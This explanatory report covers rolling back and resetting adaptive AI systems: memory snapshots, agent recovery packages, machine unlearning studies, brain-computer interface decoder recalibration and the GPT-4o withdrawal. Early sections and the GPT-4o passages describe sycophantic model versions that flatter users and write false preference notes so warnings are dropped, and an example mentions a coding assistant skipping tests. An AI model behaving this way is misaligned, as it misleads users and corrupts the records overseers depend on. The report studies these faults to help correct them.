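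A snapshot taken before the faulty version's release contains none of the notes that version wrote and no later notes based on them, so restoring it is a safer starting point than searching for bad notes. However, the snapshot may contain things the user has since asked the assistant to forget. Xu and colleagues therefore include snapshots among the places a deletion request has to cover. An operator who restores a snapshot has to repeat any deletions made after it was taken.

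### An old model with new notes

Rolling back only the weights can leave a fault in place. Suppose a chat assistant's August version omits a risk warning from 5 per cent of its answers about investments. The September version is sycophantic, and for 30 per cent of users it saves a note to memory such as "confident investor, doesn't want warnings". On 1 October, the developer restores the August weights but leaves the saved notes in memory.

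The August version rarely wrote such notes, but it follows the ones it retrieves. If it retrieves a note in 30 per cent of answers, and leaves out the warning in 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, it now leaves out the warning in 21.5 per cent of all answers (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05). An engineer who tests the restored weights with an empty memory will see the old figure of 5 per cent and conclude that the rollback worked.

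The fault also becomes harder to trace. When the August version summarises a user's notes, it may copy the false preference into a new note labelled with the August version number. A later search for notes written by the September version would miss the new note.

The developer can avoid this by restoring the parts in a particular order:

1. Stop the assistant from writing to memory, suspend any tools that act on the outside world, and stop training on new conversations.
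2. Save the present state, so that engineers can investigate the fault and undo the rollback if it makes things worse.
3. Choose a date when the weights, memory, prompts and tools worked well together, and find the saved copy of each.
4. Restore the memory from that date somewhere users can't reach it yet. Repeat any deletions they have requested since, then add later facts that came from their own words, such as the allergy.
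5. Rebuild the search index and clear any stored answers, which may still contain material from the faulty notes.
6. Load the old weights, prompts and tools with the repaired memory, and test them together.
7. Switch users to the complete set, and only then let the assistant write to memory again.

Step 4 depends on knowing which words came from the user and which came from the model. Without a record of this, the developer has to either lose the information about the allergy or keep the false preference. Some cases will be unclear even with the record. For example, a user may have asked for fewer warnings herself, but after weeks of flattery. The simplest solution is to ask her again.

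### Tools and outside actions

Step 3 is possible only if someone has saved matching copies in advance. Lonkar's procedure for agent updates includes a recovery package, which may contain:

- the previous configuration, such as the model version and prompts
- information on memory formats, because the old version may be unable to read notes that the new one saved in a different structure
- the versions of the tools and outside services that the agent used
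- feature flags, which are switches that turn functions on or off, and the routing state, which records where the system sends each request
- migration steps, which convert stored data back to the old format

If the agent has changed outside systems, recovery may also require compensating actions, which counteract earlier ones. An example is refunding a mistaken charge.

Lonkar recommends testing the whole recovery procedure instead of relying on an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. A test might show, for example, that a payment service no longer accepts the old version's request format.

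Actions are easiest to undo in an environment the developer controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's context and environment together to an earlier checkpoint. The system keeps a record of failed attempts for the agent to use when it tries again. This record is useful because it describes what went wrong, whereas the sycophantic assistant recorded its mistakes in its notes as facts about the user.

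Compensation can't undo everything. If an agent emails one customer's address to another, the company can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient may already have read it. Lonkar therefore recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes live and controlling them more strictly. An agent that only summarises documents could run the update on a small share of requests. One that changes records might first run in shadow mode, where its proposed actions are not carried out, or need a person's approval for each action.

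### Removing one user's influence from shared weights

Suppose a user's conversations helped train the shared weights, and she now wants their influence removed. Restoring the weights from before that training would remove it exactly, but the model would also lose what it has since learned from everyone else. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data and keep the rest of what the model learned, which would amount to a partial rollback.

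The usual standard of success for machine unlearning is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Because retraining is expensive, many methods instead adjust the existing model using only the unwanted examples. One of them, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error on those examples. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods can't reliably match the retrained model, because their results depend on the order in which the original model learned its data.

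A model that predicts y as w × x, with a single weight w, shows why. Each step of gradient ascent with step size η changes w by 2ηx(wx − y). If two models learned the same data in different orders and ended with slightly different weights, each step multiplies the difference between their weights by 1 + 2ηx². If that factor is 1.1, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 0.067 after 20 steps. The models are moving apart, so they can't both approach the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models with many weights.

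They also trained five Llama and Qwen models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, on instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last in training, and the researchers then applied the same unlearning methods to the refusals. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals had come last. But when a rollback uses saved copies, the latest update is the easiest to remove, because the model has learned nothing since.

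These results apply only to methods that ignore the training order and work from the unwanted data alone. A developer that keeps records of its own training has more options.

Unlearning can also look more complete than it is. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested three methods with direct and indirect questions about a subject. In Qwen3-8B, one method cut the score for direct recall from 0.311 to 0.112, but accuracy on the indirect questions fell only from 100 to 64.9 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, indirect accuracy fell to between 35 and 40 per cent, but accuracy on a sanity check also fell, from 100 to between 36.5 and 52 per cent, so the methods had done wider damage.

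*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that most methods for removing a training example's influence leave some of it behind when similar examples remain in the data. An assistant with millions of users will have many similar examples. If thousands of people rewarded flattery, removing one person's ratings should hardly change the model, because a model retrained on everyone else's ratings would also learn to flatter.

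Some methods remove data from weights and memory together. Xu and colleagues describe a test of one, SBU, on 100 medical questions. After the removal, the agent's searches never retrieved the deleted memories, but it still answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly. It may have known the answers from its general medical training, so the result doesn't prove that the removal failed. It does show that a model can still give the same answers after its memory is cleared.

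A developer with good records could restore the last weights saved before the model trained on the user's data, then retrain on everyone else's. That would take a lot of computing for a model that updates every five hours. Even then, some of the user's influence would remain, because the other people were reacting to versions of the model that her data had helped shape.

### When to roll back

An automatic rule can restore the old version as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a team to decide. But it will also act on false alarms, which become more likely the more often it checks. Lonkar recommends statistical methods designed for repeated checking, or fixed operating limits.

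An automatic rollback rule also responds only to what it measures. A threshold based on users' ratings would probably not have triggered the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025, since people who tried the update seemed to like it. Automatic rollback works best early in a release, when few people have the new version and it has written few notes. After a month, restoring everything could erase a lot of useful memory, so a person should weigh that loss against the harm from the fault.

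Deciding whether to roll back is harder when the faulty update also contains a safety fix. Suppose a coding agent handles a million tasks a day, and its old version exposes a password in 20 of them. The update cuts this to 1 but breaks working code in 5,000 more tasks. Each day back on the old version would prevent those 5,000 failures but expose 19 more passwords. A rule that counts every error equally would favor rolling back, even though a single exposed password could do more damage than all the broken code. Returning to the old version may also be more dangerous than never having updated it, because attackers can learn about the weakness from the published fix.

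Developers can sometimes avoid this choice by keeping the safety fix separate from the weights. A filter that blocks passwords in the agent's output works with either version. If the fix is in the weights, developers could restore the old version and block its access to passwords until a corrected update is ready. They could also keep the new version and change the prompt to limit the fault, as OpenAI did before its full rollback. A prompt change is quick, but engineers still have to test whether the faulty model follows the new instructions.

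## How should a model be reset when its user has adapted to it?

A rollback leaves the user's habits unchanged, so anyone planning a reset has to decide how to deal with them. There are four main options.

| Option | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old version at once | The current version is dangerous, or users have had little time to adapt to it | Large errors until the user readjusts |
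| Restore it in stages | The old version is worth returning to, the current one is safe for a while longer, and large errors would be costly | The fault stays in use for longer |
| Keep the current version and correct only the fault | The fault is separate from the behaviour the user has learned to work with | The correction may have side effects or hide a deeper fault |
| Recalibrate to the user as she now is | Her body, signals or work have changed, so the old version no longer suits her | The new version may preserve habits that were part of the problem |

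When OpenAI rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update at once in April 2025, people had used it for only a few days and had little to unlearn. After a year of use, the same rollback would have disrupted many more habits.

Correcting only the fault works best when the fault is narrow. If a coding assistant has learned a programmer's style but has started to skip tests, her employer can block untested code and leave everything else alone. Flattery would be much harder to correct this way because it can affect almost any answer.

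Recalibration is better suited to changes in a person's abilities than to changes in her preferences. A decoder that adjusts to a weaker arm helps its user. But the news reader who learned to like angry summaries will get more of them from an assistant recalibrated to her current taste.

### Lowering the gain in steps

The earlier cursor example ended with the decoder's gain, D, at 2 and the user's effort, u, at 0.5, which still moved the cursor at the right speed. But a clinician might want to restore the original gain, because any tremor in the user's arm now moves the cursor twice as far. The calculation below is an illustration that uses invented numbers and doesn't predict how real people would respond.

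Suppose the signal strength is 1, the clinician freezes the decoder, and the user corrects her effort once per session with a step size of 0.1. If e is the error, D × u − 1, the earlier rule gives:

new u = u − 0.2 × e × D

Each session therefore multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2D². If the clinician restores D = 1 at once, the cursor initially moves at half speed, an error of 0.5. Each session then removes a fifth of the remaining error, so it takes 11 sessions for the error to fall below 0.05.

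The clinician could instead halve the gain in four steps, dividing it by the fourth root of 2 (about 1.19) each time and taking the next step only when the error is below 0.05.

| Gain | Error at the start of the step | Sessions needed | Effort at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 1.41 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 1.19 | 0.19 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 6 | 0.95 |

The staged return takes 16 sessions instead of 11, but the error never exceeds about 0.19. Two larger steps would take 13 sessions, but the error would peak at 0.32. The early steps are quick because errors shrink faster at a high gain.

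A lower peak error may not be worth five extra sessions for someone moving a cursor. It probably would be if she used the same signals to steer a wheelchair, because a single large error could cause an accident.

The decoder has to stay frozen during each step of the reset. If it were suddenly returned to D = 1 and kept adapting with the same step size as the user, it would raise its gain again in response to the slow cursor. The gain would settle at about 1.2, so the clinician would have only partly restored the original decoder.

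The user must also be able to make the effort that the old gain requires. Suppose her arm has weakened and the most effort she can now make is 0.7. She completes the step at a gain of 1.41, but at 1.19 the cursor never gets faster than 0.83, and more practice won't help. The clinician should then go back to 1.41, which recalibrates the decoder to her present strength. A sudden return to D = 1 would have left her with a permanent error of 0.3.

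Two effects known from studies of movement could change these numbers. An after-effect is an error people make when they keep applying an adjustment they no longer need. For example, people who have adapted to prism glasses that shift their view to one side reach too far to the other side when they take the glasses off. Savings means that people relearn an adjustment faster than they first learned it. The calculation includes an after-effect, because the user starts with the low effort that suited the high gain, but it leaves out savings. If she had used a gain of 1 before and now relearned it with a step size of 0.2, a sudden return would take 5 sessions instead of 11, and the case for returning in stages would be weaker. Madduri's cursor experiment doesn't show how large savings would be, because nobody had to return to an old decoder.

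### Refitting a brain-controlled cursor

An old decoder can also stop working because the signals have changed. Electrodes implanted in the brain move and deteriorate, and individual neurons change how they respond. Engineers usually fix this by interrupting the user and asking him to move the cursor to a series of known targets. Because they then know where he was trying to move, they can refit the decoder.

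Wilson, Stein and colleagues, in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, describe a way to do this without the interruption. Their software works out where the user was trying to go. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of unseen states from the evidence they leave behind. In this case the unseen state is the user's target and the evidence is the path of the cursor:

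1. The software divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 points, any of which could be the target.
2. It assumes that the target has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying the same from one fiftieth of a second to the next. If the target does change, every other point is equally likely.
3. It assumes that the cursor usually heads roughly towards the target, but that its direction says less when the two are close together.
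4. It finds the sequence of targets that best explains the whole path.
5. It refits the decoder so that the brain signals at each moment produce movement towards the inferred target. Moments when the software is more confident about the target can count for more.

For example, if the cursor wobbles from side to side but keeps getting closer to the top right corner, the software infers that the user was aiming for that corner and treats the wobbles as decoder errors.

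The main participant, known as T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury and two sets of electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the hand. Wilson and colleagues used recordings from 73 sessions over five years to compare their method with two others, factor-analysis stabilisation and a neural network called ADAN, which both transform new signals to resemble the old ones so that the old decoder still works. All three methods recovered roughly 90 per cent of the performance of a decoder refitted with known targets when the signals had not changed too much, but all three failed when the signals had changed a lot.

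This suggested that frequent small updates might work better than a single large one, so the researchers tested the idea in a 60-day simulation. By the end, the original decoder was almost useless, taking 9.6 seconds to reach each target in trials capped at 10 seconds, even with its gain readjusted every day. Applying the new method once, directly from the first day to the last, cut the time to 7.9 seconds. Applying it every day cut the time to 1.5 seconds, about the same as daily refitting with known targets.

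Daily updates worked less well with factor-analysis stabilisation, because small errors accumulated from day to day. The target-inference method can correct its earlier errors because the user steers the cursor back when he sees it going the wrong way, which makes the target easier to infer. This works only while he has enough control to reach the target eventually, which is a reason to recalibrate before performance gets very bad.

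T5 then used three decoders over 28 days, in alternating blocks within each session. One used the new method, one used factor-analysis stabilisation, and one kept its original weights but corrected for shifts in the signals' average level. The new method was consistently the fastest, but the comparison with stabilisation was uneven because the new method built on the previous session's decoder, while stabilisation always went back to the first day, an approach that had failed in the simulation.

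The unchanged decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28. Wilson and colleagues think T5's brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern. A decoder that has stopped working may therefore become useful again, which is a reason to keep a copy.

A second participant, T11, had used his implant for email, web browsing and reading. The software inferred his targets from recordings of this use and trained new decoders, which the researchers tested on other recordings from the same days. The new decoders improved with more data but did not perform as well as one trained with known targets, and T11 never used them live.

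These results support recalibration when the signals have changed. They are weaker evidence about a user who has learned new habits, because the researchers did not separate the effects of behaviour from those of the electrodes and neurons. T5 also switched between decoders within each session, so the test did not measure how well he would have relearned the old one with uninterrupted practice.

The method would be hard to use in a chat assistant. A cursor user almost always wants to reach some point on the screen, which greatly limits what the software has to consider. Someone asking for advice could want many different things, and may change her mind as she reads the answer.

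### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Replacing a model with a newer one causes users much the same problem as a rollback, because they suddenly have to work with a version they haven't adapted to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The programmer Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the simultaneous retirement of older models "a big surprise".

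Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. That Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return. He also wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake" (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). By the following Tuesday he had announced that GPT-4o was back (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). Only paying users got it back, and OpenAI planned to watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Fortune, 2026).

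The second withdrawal was more gradual. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), OpenAI announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since changed the personality of newer models and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Under the announced plan, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April.

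OpenAI also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure doesn't show that everyone else had adjusted happily, because free users could no longer choose the model and some dissatisfied customers may have left. And 0.1 per cent of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would still be half a million people.

Nobody has shown that the extra six months made the change easier. Wu found that posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February, even though users had about two weeks' notice of it and none of the first removal. This suggests that time alone did not win over the people who cared most about the model. It doesn't prove that notice is useless, because the movement was better organised by then.

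Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models, and Fortune reports that some users were trying to build their own copies that way. But Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a permanent, dated copy of the later version that people had been using in ChatGPT. The newest dated copy available was from November 2024. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. One supporter had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that people could preserve it without the company's help.

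### Attachment and harm

There is good evidence that some people were attached to GPT-4o. Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 per cent expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some of these users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their working methods around its answers. They lost the benefit of that effort when the model disappeared, much as a cursor user does when someone replaces her decoder.

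The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered too. Demands for rights or a say in decisions appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. This is a correlation between kinds of language, so it can't show that giving people a choice would have prevented the protest.

Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28 per cent said nothing else could adequately replace it. The language model GPT-4o mini did most of the sorting.

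Neither collection represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. The posts in Lai's collection came from 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270. All were on one social network and used the protest's hashtag, which people who barely noticed the change had no reason to use.

The evidence that using GPT-4o harmed people is weaker. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports several wrongful-death lawsuits that mention the model, and Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* said in February 2026 that such cases were still in court. These are serious allegations, but a lawsuit doesn't establish that the model caused a death. OpenAI has said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but this is the company's assessment of its own products.

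The other question is whether losing the model harmed people. Many users described grief, and there is no reason to doubt that they were upset. But posts written in the week of the withdrawal can't show whether the harm lasted. Researchers would have to measure the same people's wellbeing before the withdrawal, soon after it and some months later. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how different GPT models respond to users, reports no known earlier published work that tested the claims behind the campaign.

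The answers would affect which option is best. If the model was harming the people most attached to it, every month of a gradual withdrawal prolonged the harm. If it wasn't, removing it overnight caused distress for little benefit. Users could be strongly attached in either case, so a developer can't use the size of a protest to decide.

### A procedure for a reset

The following steps apply to a muscle-controlled cursor and, with changes, to a chat or coding assistant. Nobody has tested the proposed sequence as a whole, and some steps have more support than others.

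1. Warn the user. Tell her what will change, when and why, and what she will have to do differently. The GPT-4o protests provide indirect evidence for this, since some users objected specifically to losing the model without notice. No experiment has established how much notice is enough.

2. Save both states. Keep the current model as well as the old one, as for any rollback. T5's results support keeping old decoders. Nobody can save a copy of the user, but a clinician can record her usual effort and errors, and a programmer can keep the prompts that work for her. That these records would make a return easier is an inference.

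3. Measure the user without help. A coding assistant's user can do a few tasks alone, while a cursor user needs a frozen decoder. There is some evidence that skill can decline unnoticed, such as the fall in unassisted detection among Polish colonoscopists. That testing people before a reset leads to a better choice is an inference, though a reasonable one, because a staged return can't succeed if the user is no longer able to do what the old version requires.

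4. Choose the option. Recalibration has the most direct evidence, from simulations and one person over 28 days. OpenAI's prompt change in April 2025 is a real case of correcting a fault quickly while keeping the model. The case for restoring a decoder in stages rests on a calculation with invented numbers, so a clinician should treat it as a plan to test.

5. Support relearning. Let the user practise on tasks where mistakes don't matter, and show her examples of where the restored version behaves differently. Research on human–AI collaboration gives this partial support, since people rely on an AI more selectively when someone has described its general behaviour to them. None of that work involved returning to an earlier version.

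6. Set a stopping rule before starting. In the staged example, no step should take more than six sessions, so the clinician might decide to go back one step if the error is still above 0.05 after ten. This would catch the user whose arm has become too weak for the old gain. There should also be a limit on effort, which the cursor's speed doesn't show. The particular limits are inferences, and each user would need her own.

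7. Follow up. Test the user and the model together after a week, a month and several months, and let the decoder adapt again only after the first of these checks. T5's unchanged decoder was almost twice as fast on day 28 as on day 14, so a single test on either day would have given a misleading picture of how well it suited him. The best timing for the checks is unknown.
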